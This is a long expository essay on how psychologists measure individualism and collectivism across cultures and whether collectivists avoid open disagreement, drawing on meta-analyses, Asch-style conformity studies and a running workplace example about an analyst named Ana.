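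Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (2002), tested the usual expectation against 83 studies from the previous two decades. Fifty of the studies compared Americans or Canadians with people in other countries, 35 compared ethnic groups within the United States, and two did both. More than 80 per cent of the studies used undergraduates. To compare results from different questionnaires, Oyserman and her colleagues divided each gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores. They called gaps below 0.4 small and gaps above 0.7 large. In the table, a positive number means the North Americans scored higher.

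| Compared with | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| South Korea | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| Hong Kong | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| China | 0.46 | −0.66 |
| Taiwan | 0.77 | −1.06 |
| India | 0.29 | −0.56 |

If the usual view is right, the individualism column should be positive and the collectivism column negative. The individualism column fits, although the gap with Japan is small. In the collectivism column, China, Taiwan and India fit well, Hong Kong fits weakly, and Japan and South Korea don't fit at all. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Taiwanese student is more collectivist than a randomly chosen American student about 77 per cent of the time, while a Japanese student is about 48 per cent of the time. Within the United States, African Americans scored 0.31 higher on individualism than White Americans.

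Few researchers had noticed this, partly because many never checked. Oyserman and colleagues also reviewed 170 studies that used individualism and collectivism to explain differences in things like self-esteem or reasoning, and only 87 had measured either one. Many of the others relied on Hofstede's country scores or assumed that their two groups differed.

Later studies have not resolved the puzzle. In 2025, researchers collected all the studies they could find that surveyed East Asians and North Americans on individualism or collectivism. They found no reliable difference in collectivism across 76 studies, according to the essay for Research Communities by Springer Nature. This pooled result could hide a real difference for one country, since "East Asia" includes both China and Japan.

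Unreliable measurement is the simplest explanation, but it fits only some countries. Random error makes a real difference look smaller, so more reliable questionnaires should show a larger one. They did for Hong Kong, where the gap in collectivism grew from −0.13 with less reliable scales to −0.49 with more reliable ones, and for China, where it grew from −0.60 to −0.77. For Japan, the more reliable scales made Americans look slightly more collectivist, at 0.12. These scales measured something consistently, but it was not the collectivism that psychologists expected to find in Japan.

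### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

Steven Heine and colleagues proposed another explanation in *What's wrong with cross-cultural comparisons of subjective Likert scales?* (2002). Answers on a Likert scale range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so people have to decide what counts as strong. Heine and colleagues argued that they do this by comparing themselves with the people around them. This is called the reference-group effect, and it can completely hide a difference between societies.

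Suppose that people's sense of duty to their families averages 8 out of 10 in one country and 5 in another. A questionnaire asks them to rate it from 1 to 7, and everyone uses 4 to mean "about as much as most people I know". Both countries then average 4. A woman who is an 8 in the first country answers 4, while a man who is a 7 in the second answers 6, so he appears more dutiful than she does. Within each country, more dutiful people still give higher answers, so a psychologist who tested the questionnaire in only one of the countries would find nothing wrong with it.

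Heine and colleagues found that experts on East Asia and North America agreed that East Asians were more collectivist, although the questionnaires did not show it. They then changed the group people compared themselves with, and the expected differences grew. In his earlier essay for the Association for Psychological Science, Talhelm accepts this as good evidence that Japanese people give themselves lower ratings for collectivism because they implicitly compare themselves with other Japanese people.

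One weakness of the experiment is that participants asked to compare themselves with "most North Americans" may rely on a stereotype of North Americans. If Japanese participants believe that Americans care only about themselves, they will rate themselves as more collectivist, whether or not the belief is true. The experts may also hold this stereotype, so their agreement doesn't show that the difference is real.

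Comparing groups within the same country is a better test because they have more similar people around them. Heine and colleagues found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds within one country than between people in different countries. The figures from Oyserman and colleagues support this only in part. Asian Americans scored higher on collectivism than white Americans, as expected, whereas Japanese and Koreans in their own countries did not. But the differences within the United States were generally smaller than those between countries, possibly because Asian Americans had grown up in American schools and become more like their classmates.

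The reference-group effect also can't explain everything in the table. If people compare themselves partly with their neighbours and partly with some fixed standard, the gap between two countries shrinks but keeps its direction. It disappears only if people compare themselves with their neighbours alone. This effect could explain the table by itself only if Japanese students compared themselves almost entirely with other Japanese, while Taiwanese students hardly compared themselves with other Taiwanese. Nobody has given a good reason why the two groups should differ so much.

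Vague wording probably makes the problem worse. In Talhelm's example, a high-school student in Shanghai and a New Yorker could agree equally strongly with the questionnaire item "I often 'do my own thing'", though the student might be thinking of wearing red shoes and the New Yorker of living alone for 30 years. Kaiping Peng and colleagues therefore recommended asking about concrete situations, which leave people less room to supply their own standard.

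### Agreeing with more of everything

People also differ in how readily they agree with statements in general. Some agree both that they do their own thing and that "to me, pleasure is spending time with others", although psychologists wrote these items to capture opposite attitudes. If this habit, called acquiescence, is more common in one country than another, it distorts the comparison.

In an invented example, Americans average 5.4 on individualist statements and 5.0 on collectivist ones, on a scale from 1 to 7, while Japanese respondents average 4.3 and 4.5. The raw averages make the Americans look more collectivist by half a point. But the Americans prefer the individualist statements by 0.4, and the Japanese prefer the collectivist ones by 0.2. The expected difference appears once a researcher adjusts for how much each group agrees with everything. The formula for Hofstede's questionnaire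 subtracts some answers from others for a similar reason.

Real results for Japan look somewhat like this. *Development and validation of the Japanese version of the Auckland individualism and collectivism scale* (Noda, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier comparison that used Triandis's four types. Americans scored higher than Japanese on horizontal individualism, horizontal collectivism and vertical collectivism, and the two groups did not differ significantly on vertical individualism. A group that scores higher on both a quality and its supposed opposite may simply be more inclined to agree with questionnaire statements. The small positive numbers for Japan in both columns of the earlier table also fit this explanation.

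A general habit of agreeing doesn't explain the Chinese results so well, because it would move both scores in the same direction. Chinese respondents scored lower than Americans on individualism and higher on collectivism.

Correcting for acquiescence can also hide real differences. Someone who values her independence and her family equally strongly will agree with both kinds of statement. The correction removes that agreement as if it were only a habit, so she gets the same result as someone who cares little about either. This matters most in Latin America, where people in many countries scored higher than Americans on both individualism and collectivism. Subtracting one score from the other can't show whether they agree too readily or, as *Outside the "Cultural Binary"* suggests, hold both sets of values.

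### Checking that the items work alike

Before comparing two countries' averages, researchers can test whether a questionnaire works the same way in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and usually check it in three steps. They ask whether the items fall into the same groups in both countries, whether each item is as strongly related to the trait it is supposed to measure in one country as in the other, and whether people with the same amount of the trait give the same answer on average. Only passing the last step makes it safe to compare averages.

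In *Is individualism-collectivism associated with self-control?*, Li, Vazsonyi and Dou (2018) gave Triandis and Gelfand's questionnaire to 542 students in a large southern Chinese city and 446 in the south-eastern United States. On a scale from 1 to 9, the Chinese students averaged 6.75 for collectivism and the Americans 6.72. The Chinese students also averaged slightly higher for individualism, at 6.26 to the Americans' 6.15, although Hofstede's individualism scores are 20 for China and 91 for the United States.

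However, the items did not work in quite the same way in both countries. Li and colleagues measured how well their statistical model fit the data, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit. When they required each item to be tied equally closely to its trait in both countries, the index fell from 0.873 to 0.854, more than the 0.01 drop they had decided beforehand to accept. They brought the drop within that limit by letting three of the 16 items differ between the countries, and called the questionnaire "roughly equivalent". This was reasonable for studying how collectivism relates to self-control, as they intended, but they did not report the further test needed to compare averages.

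One questionnaire item, "Parents and children must stay together as much as possible," could produce misleading scores in a country where many parents work in distant cities and leave their children with grandparents. People there may agree strongly because they miss one another, and so get a higher collectivism score than equally dutiful people elsewhere who see their parents every day.

So the near-identical scores do not prove that Chinese and American students are equally collectivist. But failing such a test does not show that either group is more collectivist, and the students may really be similar. Li and colleagues note that richer regions tend to be more individualist and that university life in the two countries may have become much alike.

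### The possibility that Japan is not collectivist

The explanations so far mostly assume that East Asians are more collectivist and that something keeps the questionnaires from showing it. Two Japanese psychologists, Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka, question whether the Japanese are more collectivist. They reviewed studies that compared Japanese and Americans directly and found that most did not support what they call the "common view". University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* reports that Japanese psychologists have been making this case since the late 1990s and trace the stereotype to the Second World War. Takano and Osaka suggest that observers mistook how people acted under the pressure of circumstances for a lasting national character.

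If people in Japan rate themselves against other Japanese, questionnaire studies will keep finding no difference from the United States, however large the real one is, so counting more of these studies does little to show that the questionnaires are right. But Japan and the United States also score the same on Pelham's index, which relies largely on what people do rather than how they describe themselves. It includes measures such as divorce rates, which don't depend on whom people compare themselves with.

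Japan's wealth may partly explain why the expected differences are missing. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan now score highly on individualism, which rises with economic development, according to the University of Sussex. The change had probably begun by the time of Hofstede's survey, because Japanese workers became more individualist between his first and second rounds, only a few years apart. Even his published score for Japan was near the middle of the scale, so researchers who used Japan as their standard example of a collectivist country were going beyond the data they often cited.

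The argument is much weaker for China and Taiwan, where the studies up to 1999 found moderate to large differences. It also can't explain why a comparison of the same two countries can reverse when the questions change, as it did for Hong Kong. Explaining that requires looking at what the questions were about.

### Warmth and duty

Oyserman and colleagues sorted the items of 27 scales by subject and found that researchers agreed on little beyond a core. The core of individualism was valuing personal independence, which appeared in 83 per cent of the scales, and the core of collectivism was a sense of duty to the group, which appeared in 85 per cent. Some collectivism scales also measured whether people enjoyed belonging to groups, while others measured whether they sought advice, avoided disagreements or respected authority.

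These choices had large effects. The table shows the gap in collectivism between North Americans and people elsewhere on scales with and without items on a given subject. As before, a positive number means the North Americans scored higher.

| Compared with | Subject | With such items | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Enjoying belonging to groups | 0.41 | −0.34 |
| Hong Kong | Behaving differently in different situations | −0.61 | 0.09 |
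| China | Keeping harmony in the group | −0.98 | −0.23 |
| China | Seeking advice and feeling related to others | −0.54 | −1.27 |
| Japan | Keeping harmony in the group | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Japan | Preferring to work in groups | −0.07 | 0.34 |

People in Hong Kong scored as more or less collectivist than Americans depending on whether the scale included items about belonging. Oyserman and colleagues suggest that Americans enjoy belonging to groups partly because they choose them, which fits well with individualism. Items about harmony, typically statements like "I make an effort to avoid disagreements with my group members", widened the gap between Americans and Chinese. But on scales with harmony items, Americans scored as slightly more collectivist than the Japanese, who have a reputation for avoiding open disagreement. Individualism scores also depended on which items were included. Americans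 scored 0.49 above the Japanese on scales with items about being unique and 0.66 below them on scales without such items.

The studies compared here also differed in their samples and in their other questions, so the subject of the items may not be the only reason their results differ. Some of the figures depend on just two or three studies. Still, small changes in scales or samples gave very different results, which Fiske (2002), in *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, saw as a challenge to the concepts themselves.

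Talhelm thinks much of this pattern arose because researchers, most of them in North America and Europe, pictured collectivists as warm and cooperative and wrote questions to match, such as "I like sharing little things with my neighbors". Friendly people everywhere agree with such statements. Chicago Booth notes that some of the questions were even about warmth toward strangers. But in his view, close ties in collectivist societies are more about obligation and can bring a good deal of tension. He cites an anthropologist who described Japanese rice-farming villages where people stayed outwardly harmonious because they had to share irrigation water, but still held grudges. A psychologist found that people in Ghana were much more likely than Americans to believe that their friends were secretly plotting against them.

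The older scales also contained some questions about duties to particular people, and these tended to show the expected differences. Talhelm and colleagues therefore built a new scale around duties of this kind, such as families caring for ageing parents at home, and called what it measures "responsibilism". Their study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. According to ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism* (2026), they tested the scale on 12,247 people in 100 countries that together have about 90 per cent of the world's population. Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia, and North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The scores overlapped little with those from eight of the most-cited collectivism scales.

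Finding the expected order of regions doesn't prove that the scale works, because a researcher can produce that order by dropping questions until East Asia scores above America, whether or not the difference is real. Talhelm and colleagues therefore also compared each country's score with other measures, including how many people live alone, whether people donate blood to relatives or to strangers, and whether they think a person should lie in court for a friend. The new scale predicted these better than the older ones did. This is good evidence that it measures something real, although these outcomes are closely related to duties towards family and friends. The evidence would be stronger if the scale also predicted behavior less related to family, such as how people act in meetings.

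Psychologists also disagree about whether family duty is the core of collectivism, one part of it, or something separate. Those who think it is separate could say that Talhelm has measured family obligation well but left the rest of collectivism unexplained. The Auckland scale, which Noda and colleagues translated, is closer to Talhelm's view. Its developers started with 353 items and dropped those about closeness because they did not hold together well and seemed to reflect personal circumstances more than culture.

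Chicago Booth reports that the new results confirm a clear cultural divide between East and West. Nine months earlier, the University of Sussex had described that contrast as debunked, but the two studies measured different things. The Sussex announcement describes an index by Akaliyski and colleagues that combines freedom as opposed to conformity, tolerance of differences, and equality as opposed to discrimination. A woman in Osaka could be tolerant and believe in equality and also take it for granted that her mother will move in with her. That index would correctly classify her as individualist, while the newer measure would correctly classify her as collectivist.

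Understanding collectivism as duty rather than warmth may also change what we expect about disagreement. Talhelm asked people to imagine a friend who advised them to break up with a new boyfriend. Americans tended to say they would look for more supportive friends, while people in China tended to think the friend was being supportive. An adviser who avoids unwelcome opinions because a user comes from a "collectivist" country could therefore be doing the opposite of what the culture expects, at least among close friends.

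Other researchers have split the concepts further. *Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy* used data from more than 7,000 adults in 55 cultural groups to identify seven dimensions of selfhood, which are listed in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Beyond East and West Differences*. Self-reliance and self-expression are separate dimensions, so a person can be self-sufficient and still keep her opinions to herself. Kitayama and Salvador (2024) propose that interdependence takes different forms in different regions, mainly conflict avoidance in much of East Asia and arguing to resolve conflict in South Asia. If so, a questionnaire that treats avoiding disagreements as a sign of collectivism will underestimate how collectivist many Indians are.

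### The trouble with Hofstede's current questionnaire

The VSM 2013 itself has problems. In Gerlach and Eriksson's data, its individualism scale had an alpha of only 0.04. Its power distance scale was even worse, with an alpha of −0.71 and a correlation of 0.17 with the published scores.

A negative alpha looks like a mistake, since it seems strange for a scale to be less consistent than not consistent at all. But alpha depends on how the items correlate with one another, and correlations can be negative. For a scale of k items, each adjusted to have the same spread, and with an average correlation of r between pairs of items, the formula is:

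**alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

With four items, an alpha of 0.70 requires an average correlation between items of about 0.37. An alpha of 0.04 means an average of about 0.01, so a country's answer to one question barely predicts its answers to the others. An alpha of −0.71 means an average of about −0.12. Countries that scored high on one power-distance item tended to score slightly lower on the rest, so the scores partly cancelled out when added together.

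A country's power-distance score rises when people are afraid to contradict their boss and falls when they want their boss to consult them. But people who are afraid to speak up might badly want to be consulted because nobody ever asks them. Their two answers would then push the score in opposite directions, even though both came from having a domineering boss.

Paul Spector and colleagues had already found low and even negative alphas when they tested the 1994 version in 23 countries. Hofstede replied in 2002 that the scale must be reliable because the country scores were well established as valid. He also suggested that poorly matched samples might be to blame. The first argument has some logic, because random scores could not keep matching outside facts about countries. But most of the outside evidence concerned scores from the old IBM questions, for which Hofstede had reported alphas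 of 0.77 for individualism and 0.84 for power distance. That evidence doesn't show that the 1994 version, which used different questions, works too.

Researchers could check his point about samples. Spector and Cary Cooper took their participants' backgrounds into account and found no improvement. Gerlach and Eriksson repeated their analysis with only the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, a closely matched group. Alpha rose to 0.13 for individualism and −0.34 for power distance, which is still far too low. They also checked whether their samples, mostly young people in cities, were too unusual to represent their countries. Their country averages on a different measure, how much people value autonomy, correlated at 0.65 with those from the World Values Survey, which uses nationally representative samples. Since the same people gave sensible results on the autonomy questions and poor ones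 on Hofstede's, Hofstede's questions are the more likely problem.

Gerlach and Eriksson acknowledge that students may still be a bad choice for a survey about bosses and job security, because many have never had a full-time job. The published scores are also old, and countries may have changed since. But when Gerlach and Eriksson used scores based on studies from 2000 to 2010 instead, the correlation for individualism rose only from 0.23 to 0.41, and the correlation for power distance fell to 0.14.

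Answers to the question about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss correlated at only 0.14 with the published power-distance scores. The highest correlation for any question, 0.54, was for whether firms should avoid giving a subordinate two bosses. Gerlach and Eriksson recommend that researchers use other measures.

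## Who disagrees openly, and whether the scale predicts it

Many writers on culture believe that individualists say what they think, while collectivists keep quiet to protect harmony. If they are right, developers could use a country's score to estimate how bluntly a chatbot should correct the people who live there. Sorensen and Oyserman (2009) give the usual explanation in *Collectivism, Effects On Relationships*. People who see their groups as permanent need to fit in and avoid giving offence, so they learn to restrain themselves and read between the lines.

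Oyserman and her colleagues reviewed 71 studies of relationships, 16 of them about workplaces, and found that individualism was associated with more direct communication and collectivism with different ways of saving face. American supervisors, for instance, were more likely to prefer being direct with employees. The differences were often moderate to large but varied greatly between studies. Many of the studies assumed differences in collectivism without measuring them, however, so the results don't show that the scale itself predicts how people communicate.

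Suppose a manager tells a meeting that sales rose by 12 per cent this year. Ana, an analyst, knows that 12 per cent was last year's figure and that this year's is 4, but she doesn't correct him. Researchers have offered several reasons why someone in her position might stay silent, and these reasons lead to different predictions about when she would speak.

### Three reasons to hold back

Stella Ting-Toomey, a communication scholar, began developing face-negotiation theory in the 1980s. Face is the image of themselves that people present to others and want others to respect. In a conflict, people can try to protect their own face, the other person's, or both. Ting-Toomey expected individualists to care more about their own face and so to press their case. She expected collectivists to care more about the other person's face and so to avoid or soften the conflict. On this account, Ana keeps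 quiet because disagreeing would embarrass her manager in front of six colleagues. She might well tell him afterwards in his office.

John Oetzel and Ting-Toomey reported a test of the theory in 2003, with 768 people in China, Germany, Japan and the United States. People who cared more about their own face tended to report a more dominating style in conflicts. Those who cared more about the other person's face tended to report more avoidance, but also more effort to find a solution that suited both sides. So wanting to protect someone's face doesn't have to mean leaving their mistake uncorrected. The participants were describing their own behavior, and may have described it too favorably.

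The anthropologist Edward T. Hall drew a different contrast in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In high-context communication, people rely on the setting and on what they already know about each other, so their words can be brief or vague. In low-context communication, they put nearly everything into words. Suppose Ana asks her manager, "Is that the figure from the new report?" In a high-context office, everyone would understand her to mean that the number is wrong, and the manager would promise to check it. In a low-context office, he might say yes and carry on. Ana has disagreed in both offices, but the minutes would show no disagreement in either. Counting how often a chatbot tells users that they are wrong can miss indirect disagreement in a similar way. Hall relied on observation and did not score countries, so researchers cannot simply check his contrast against Hofstede's numbers.

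Another reason people hold back is that a quarrel can damage a relationship. According to *Outside the "Cultural Binary"*, people with few alternatives have more to lose from this, so they have more reason to be careful. Relational mobility is how freely people in a society can choose and leave relationships. In a survey of 39 countries, the societies with the lowest relational mobility included Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and those with the highest included Colombia, Venezuela, Mexico and Brazil. If this is Ana's reason, her silence depends on the job market as much as on her values. An American who works for the only employer in a small town might be just as careful.

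### Agreeing with a wrong majority

The best-known experiments on this subject are Solomon Asch's, from the 1950s. He asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The other people in the room were secretly working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do the task without this pressure hardly ever make a mistake, but in the main series, published in 1956, participants gave the wrong answer on 37 per cent of those 12 rounds.

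Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, collected 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people went along with the majority 29 per cent of the time, though single experiments ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. Bond and Smith included only experiments that used Asch's line task, so differences between countries are unlikely to come from differences in the task. They found that participants conformed less in countries that Hofstede scored as more individualist, after allowing for the year of the experiment, the size of the majority, the share of women and several other features.

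After these adjustments, each additional point of individualism lowered conformity by 0.007 standard deviations. The United States scores 53 points above Brazil, so the expected gap between them is about 0.37 standard deviations. If conformity followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Brazilian participant would conform more than a randomly chosen American about 60 per cent of the time. Conformity also fell by 0.009 standard deviations a year, or 0.36 over four decades, which is about as large as the expected gap between the two countries.

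Individualism was a stronger predictor than any other feature, including the size of the majority. But all the features together accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation between experiments, and individualism alone for about 4 per cent.

Bond and Smith repeated the analysis with scores from two other international surveys of values, got similar results, and considered this strong support for the link. However, they used the same experiments each time, and 97 of the 133 were in the United States. Outside the United States, the analysis with Hofstede's scores used 33 experiments from 14 countries, most of which contributed only one. The largest effect in the collection came from Indians living in Fiji, to whom Bond and Smith gave India's score.

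Conformity declined over time, and experiments in less individualist countries tended to be more recent. This is probably why the gap between countries is smaller without any adjustments, at 0.004 per point, or about 0.21 between the United States and Brazil. The larger estimate assumes that conformity fell at the same rate everywhere, which Bond and Smith themselves thought highly unlikely. It may also have stopped falling. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter from a network that promotes reproducible research, describes Franzen and Mader's close replication of Asch's work, published in 2023. Their participants, students in Switzerland, gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, almost as often as Asch's had, although Switzerland is fairly individualist on Hofstede's scale.

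Whether people disagree openly may also depend on who else is present. In one experiment, Japanese students, most of whom faced a majority of strangers, conformed less than Americans had in a similar study, and some seemed to go against the majority on purpose. Two other researchers in Japan found much more conformity among friends than among strangers, as Triandis's emphasis on the in-group would suggest. But a third study compared three kinds of relationship and did not find the expected differences.

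Asch's method also allows a rough test of the face explanation. Someone who goes along with a group to avoid embarrassing anybody has no reason to conform when the others will never learn her answer. In 14 of the experiments, the majority did not learn the participant's answer, yet conformity was not significantly lower. Bond and Smith expected privacy to matter more in some cultures than in others, but they had too few experiments to test this.

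They also doubted that "conformity" was a fair name for what they had measured. Where people value harmony, agreeing in public while disagreeing in private may be good manners, and insisting on the right answer may seem tactless. Nothing important depended on the length of a line, and someone who lets a mistake about it pass might still object to a sales figure that could cost her company money.

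### Disputes with friends and with strangers

In a study published in 1987, Kwok Leung, a psychologist in Hong Kong, had people in Hong Kong and the United States read about a dispute and rate different ways of settling it. The Hong Kong Chinese liked bargaining and mediation more than the Americans did. Leung explained this partly by their expectation that these methods would reduce hostility between the two sides.

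The participants in Hong Kong seem to have wanted to limit the damage from a disagreement rather than hide it. People who bargain have to tell the other side what they want and why its offer is not good enough, and people who go to a mediator have to set out their complaint. Researchers nevertheless often cite this result as evidence that collectivists avoid conflict.

In a second study, published in 1988, Leung asked people how likely they would be to pursue a dispute with a friend or with a stranger. The Chinese participants were less likely than the Americans to pursue one with a friend and more likely to pursue one with a stranger. A single score for "avoids conflict" would therefore have been wrong about either friends or strangers, whichever country it ranked higher. Leung's participants responded to written cases, and he compared only two places, so the result may not hold for collectivist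 societies in general. But it fits with Sorensen and Oyserman's report that Japanese and Koreans describe a larger difference than Americans do between how they treat in-group members and strangers.

This makes it hard to predict what Ana will do from her country's score, even if the score is accurate. Her manager might be someone she has worked with for ten years and whose children she knows, or a consultant who arrived last week. A collectivist might be more careful than an individualist in the first case and less careful in the second.

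### How groups judge dissenters

People deciding whether to speak up also consider how others will react. *The Impact of Individualist and Collectivist Group Norms* (Hornsey, Jetten and colleagues, 2006) reports two experiments on such reactions, with 113 and 87 participants. The researchers led participants to believe that their group valued either individualism or collectivism, then had them evaluate a group member who had either agreed or disagreed with the rest of the group.

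When the group's norm was collectivist, people gave higher ratings to members who agreed than to members who dissented. This preference was weaker when the norm was individualist, but only among people who identified strongly with the group. In the second experiment, participants learned that someone had dissented but not what the person thought, so they can't have marked the dissenter down simply for holding an opinion they disliked.

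The most committed members became more tolerant of dissent. A loyal member of a group that values independence has a reason to respect people who think for themselves. Tolerating dissent can therefore be a way of following the group's norms, and loyalty does not have to make people quiet.

Hornsey and colleagues changed the norm in their experiments, so they could show that it affected people's judgements, which is hard to do by comparing countries. The experiments were small, though, and they measured how people judge dissenters, which may differ from how willing people are to dissent. Still, the results suggest that a team's norms could matter even within one national culture. A research group in Seoul might expect its members to challenge every claim, while a law firm in Chicago might treat a junior lawyer's objection as disloyal. Ana's willingness to disagree may therefore depend more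 on her team than on her national culture.

### Bosses and equals

Ana might also have stayed silent if a colleague had given the wrong figure. But the man who gave it is her manager, and she may think it is not her place to contradict him. Hofstede's question about subordinates who are afraid to contradict their boss counts only towards power distance, so a country can score as individualist and still have employees who are afraid to correct a manager.

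France scores high on both individualism and power distance. If both scores measure what they are supposed to, French employees should argue freely with colleagues but be more careful with their bosses. An observer who attended only meetings with senior managers might conclude that the French protect harmony, while one who ate lunch with the staff might conclude that they disagree openly.

The Asch experiments give some support for keeping the two kinds of reticence apart. Bond and Smith found that power distance did not significantly predict conformity, which makes sense because the majority usually seemed to be fellow students with no authority over the participant. Rank may still have played some part, since conformity was higher in countries where people thought status should depend more on inherited position than on achievement. But those countries also tended to be less individualist,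 so it is hard to tell which of the two mattered.

The question about contradicting a boss also has weaknesses. Respondents report how often, in their experience, subordinates are afraid to do so, which means a confident employee with timid colleagues could answer "always". Someone who keeps quiet out of respect rather than fear could truthfully answer "never". The answers that Gerlach and Eriksson collected had almost no relation to Hofstede's published scores and, across 43 countries, correlated at only 0.17 with the newer scores from Taras and colleagues. A high power-distance score is therefore weak evidence that people in a country are afraid to correct their bosses.

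Minkov's individualism scale already includes a question about arguing with people of equal rank. If his scores predicted how often people say they avoid conflict, part of the match would come from asking nearly the same thing twice. Observing what people do in meetings would be a better test.

### Collectivist societies where people speak up

Evidence from Latin America challenges the claim that collectivists keep quiet. *Outside the "Cultural Binary"* brings together four large international projects that asked people how they see themselves. One of them, *Beyond the 'east–west' dichotomy*, measured seven dimensions of selfhood, including a preference for expressing oneself over keeping harmony. People who score high on this dimension say what they think even if it is inappropriate for the situation. Latin American samples were clearly more independent than East Asian ones on this dimension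 and four others.

The gaps on these five dimensions ranged from 1.33 to 2.5 standard deviations. They look so large partly because they compare sample averages, which vary much less than individuals do. They also rely on self-reports, although the researchers adjusted for people's tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. On another of the seven dimensions, Latin Americans were the most open to other people's influence when making decisions. A woman in Bogotá might therefore take her parents' advice about her new job even after telling them plainly that they are wrong.

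High relational mobility could explain this outspokenness, since people can take more risks in relationships they are free to leave. Latin American societies also tend to have looser norms than East Asian ones. But the two regions differ in many other ways, including their religions, farming and colonial history, and comparing the regions can't show which of these differences matter.

Kitayama and Salvador (2024), in *Cultural Psychology*, do not accept that Latin Americans have independent selves. They think Latin Americans express emotions to build relationships. As evidence, they describe a study in which European Americans and people from Chile, Colombia and Mexico reported how strongly they would express various emotions in different situations. The Latin Americans were especially likely to express friendly feelings when something bad had happened to somebody else, while the European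 Americans were especially likely to express feelings such as pride when something good had happened to themselves.

Both sides accept that Latin Americans are expressive, but they disagree about why. Comforting a friend, though, is very different from telling her that she is wrong. The preference for self-expression over harmony is closer to open disagreement, but the evidence for it comes from a questionnaire. There is little behavioural evidence. Bond and Smith had only three experiments from Latin America, all from Brazil. Some researchers there found about as much conformity as Asch had, while others found more than among Americans. So it is reasonable to doubt that Latin Americans keep quiet because they are collectivists, but nobody has shown that they correct each other more than people elsewhere do.

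India raises a similar problem. Its score on Hofstede's individualism scale is close to Japan's, so the scale doesn't predict that Indians will argue more than the Japanese. But Kitayama and Salvador describe argument as a normal part of social relations in South Asia. In one study they cite, Indians who tried to influence others did so more to help those people than to impose their own views. They also cite research in which South Asians in American companies and business schools were more likely than East Asians to become leaders, partly because they were more willing to argue their case. Emigrants may differ from people who stay, and Kitayama and Salvador call the evidence on South Asian argument limited.

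In some collectivist societies, even anger can be proper. Honour is a person's worth in their own eyes and in the community's, and others can take it away. In cultures that value it highly, including many in the Arab world and around the Mediterranean, someone who ignores an insult may lose standing, and so may their family. Sorensen and Oyserman note that anger can be an appropriate way to restore honour. The psychologists Angela Leung and Dov Cohen associate honour with competition between rough equals, and face with settled hierarchies where people mostly cooperate. They regard both as forms of collectivism, but a person who has been slighted is expected to react in an honour culture and to stay calm in a face culture.

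One study compared how intensely students felt emotions such as pride and anger with how intensely they felt emotions such as closeness and guilt. Students in Lebanon, Egypt and five Mediterranean countries were more like students in the United States and Britain than like students in East Asia. Psychologists usually take strong pride and anger as a sign of an independent self. But in another study, Moroccan students reported these emotions more intensely after thinking about how they resembled their families than after thinking about how they differed from them. This suggests that anger can go with a sense of belonging, though it is one result from a method whose results have often failed to replicate in other areas of psychology.

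Concern for honour could lead Ana either to keep quiet in the meeting or to speak up. Her manager might take a public correction as an insult, which would be a good reason for her to be careful. But if he blamed her in front of everyone for giving him the wrong figure, she might have to defend herself at once, or her colleagues might think less of her.

### What would make Ana speak

Each explanation of Ana's silence leads to a different prediction about what would end it.

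| If Ana is quiet because… | she should speak when… |
|---|---|
| her manager would lose face | she can see him alone after the meeting |
| she thinks her hint was clear enough | he has plainly missed it |
| she can't afford to damage the relationship | she has a good job offer elsewhere |
| all her colleagues seem to agree with him | one of them also expresses doubt |
| he is her boss | someone of her own rank makes the same mistake |
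| her team dislikes dissenters | she joins a team that values independent opinions |
| he would take a correction as an insult | she can blame the mistake on an out-of-date report |

Asch tested the change in the fourth row and found that a single ally sharply reduced conformity. An observer could check some of the others without an experiment. If Ana corrects a colleague's figures ten minutes later, in front of the same people, rank is a likely reason for her earlier silence. If she emails her manager that evening, she probably wasn't too frightened to contradict him and may have wanted to spare him embarrassment.

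The reasons can also overlap. A job offer would make Ana less dependent on her manager's goodwill and weaken his authority over her. To find out which effect mattered, an observer would need to see how she treats colleagues of equal rank whom she can't easily avoid.

Meetings in two countries could therefore be equally quiet for different reasons. In one country, the manager might find three messages about the wrong figure after the meeting, while in the other he might repeat the error to the board the following week because nobody had told him.

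## Social order: strict rules, hierarchy and sanctions

People can want order for quite different reasons. Collectivists have a reputation for liking it, as well as for avoiding open disagreement, on the reasoning that people who put the group first will also want clear rules, respect authority and approve of punishing anyone who disobeys.

Suppose a party in a block of flats is still going at two in the morning. Amir wants it to stop because his mother can't sleep, so he is acting out of duty to his in-group. Bela accepts a hierarchy and waits for the building manager to act, since she thinks it is for him to decide. Carlos relies on a strict norm when he knocks on the door and says that everybody knows music stops at ten. Dina trusts the state, so she calls the police and expects them to come. Researchers often treat several of these attitudes as parts of collectivism, but a person or a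 country can have one without the others. Amir, for example, may feel a duty to his mother but ignore the ten o'clock rule when she is away.

### Order as a collectivist value

None of Hofstede's current individualism questions mentions order, but the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz built a scale that includes it. *Causes of Culture* (Schwartz, 2009) contrasts autonomy with embeddedness, in which people find meaning in life by identifying with their in-group, sharing its way of life and working towards its goals. Embedded cultures also try to keep things as they are and discourage anything that might disrupt the group's solidarity or the traditional order.

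A country's embeddedness score is the average importance that people there give to 15 values. These include social order, obedience, respect for tradition, politeness, self-discipline, national security, family security, and honouring parents and elders. Egypt and Yemen score especially high, and Switzerland and Austria especially low.

Schwartz tested whether these 15 values belong together by comparing their average ratings across 195 samples of people from 70 countries. The ratings tended to rise and fall together. So societies that care more about honouring parents also tend to care more about social order, which supports the usual view of collectivists. But this is a pattern among group averages, so it may not hold among individual Egyptians.

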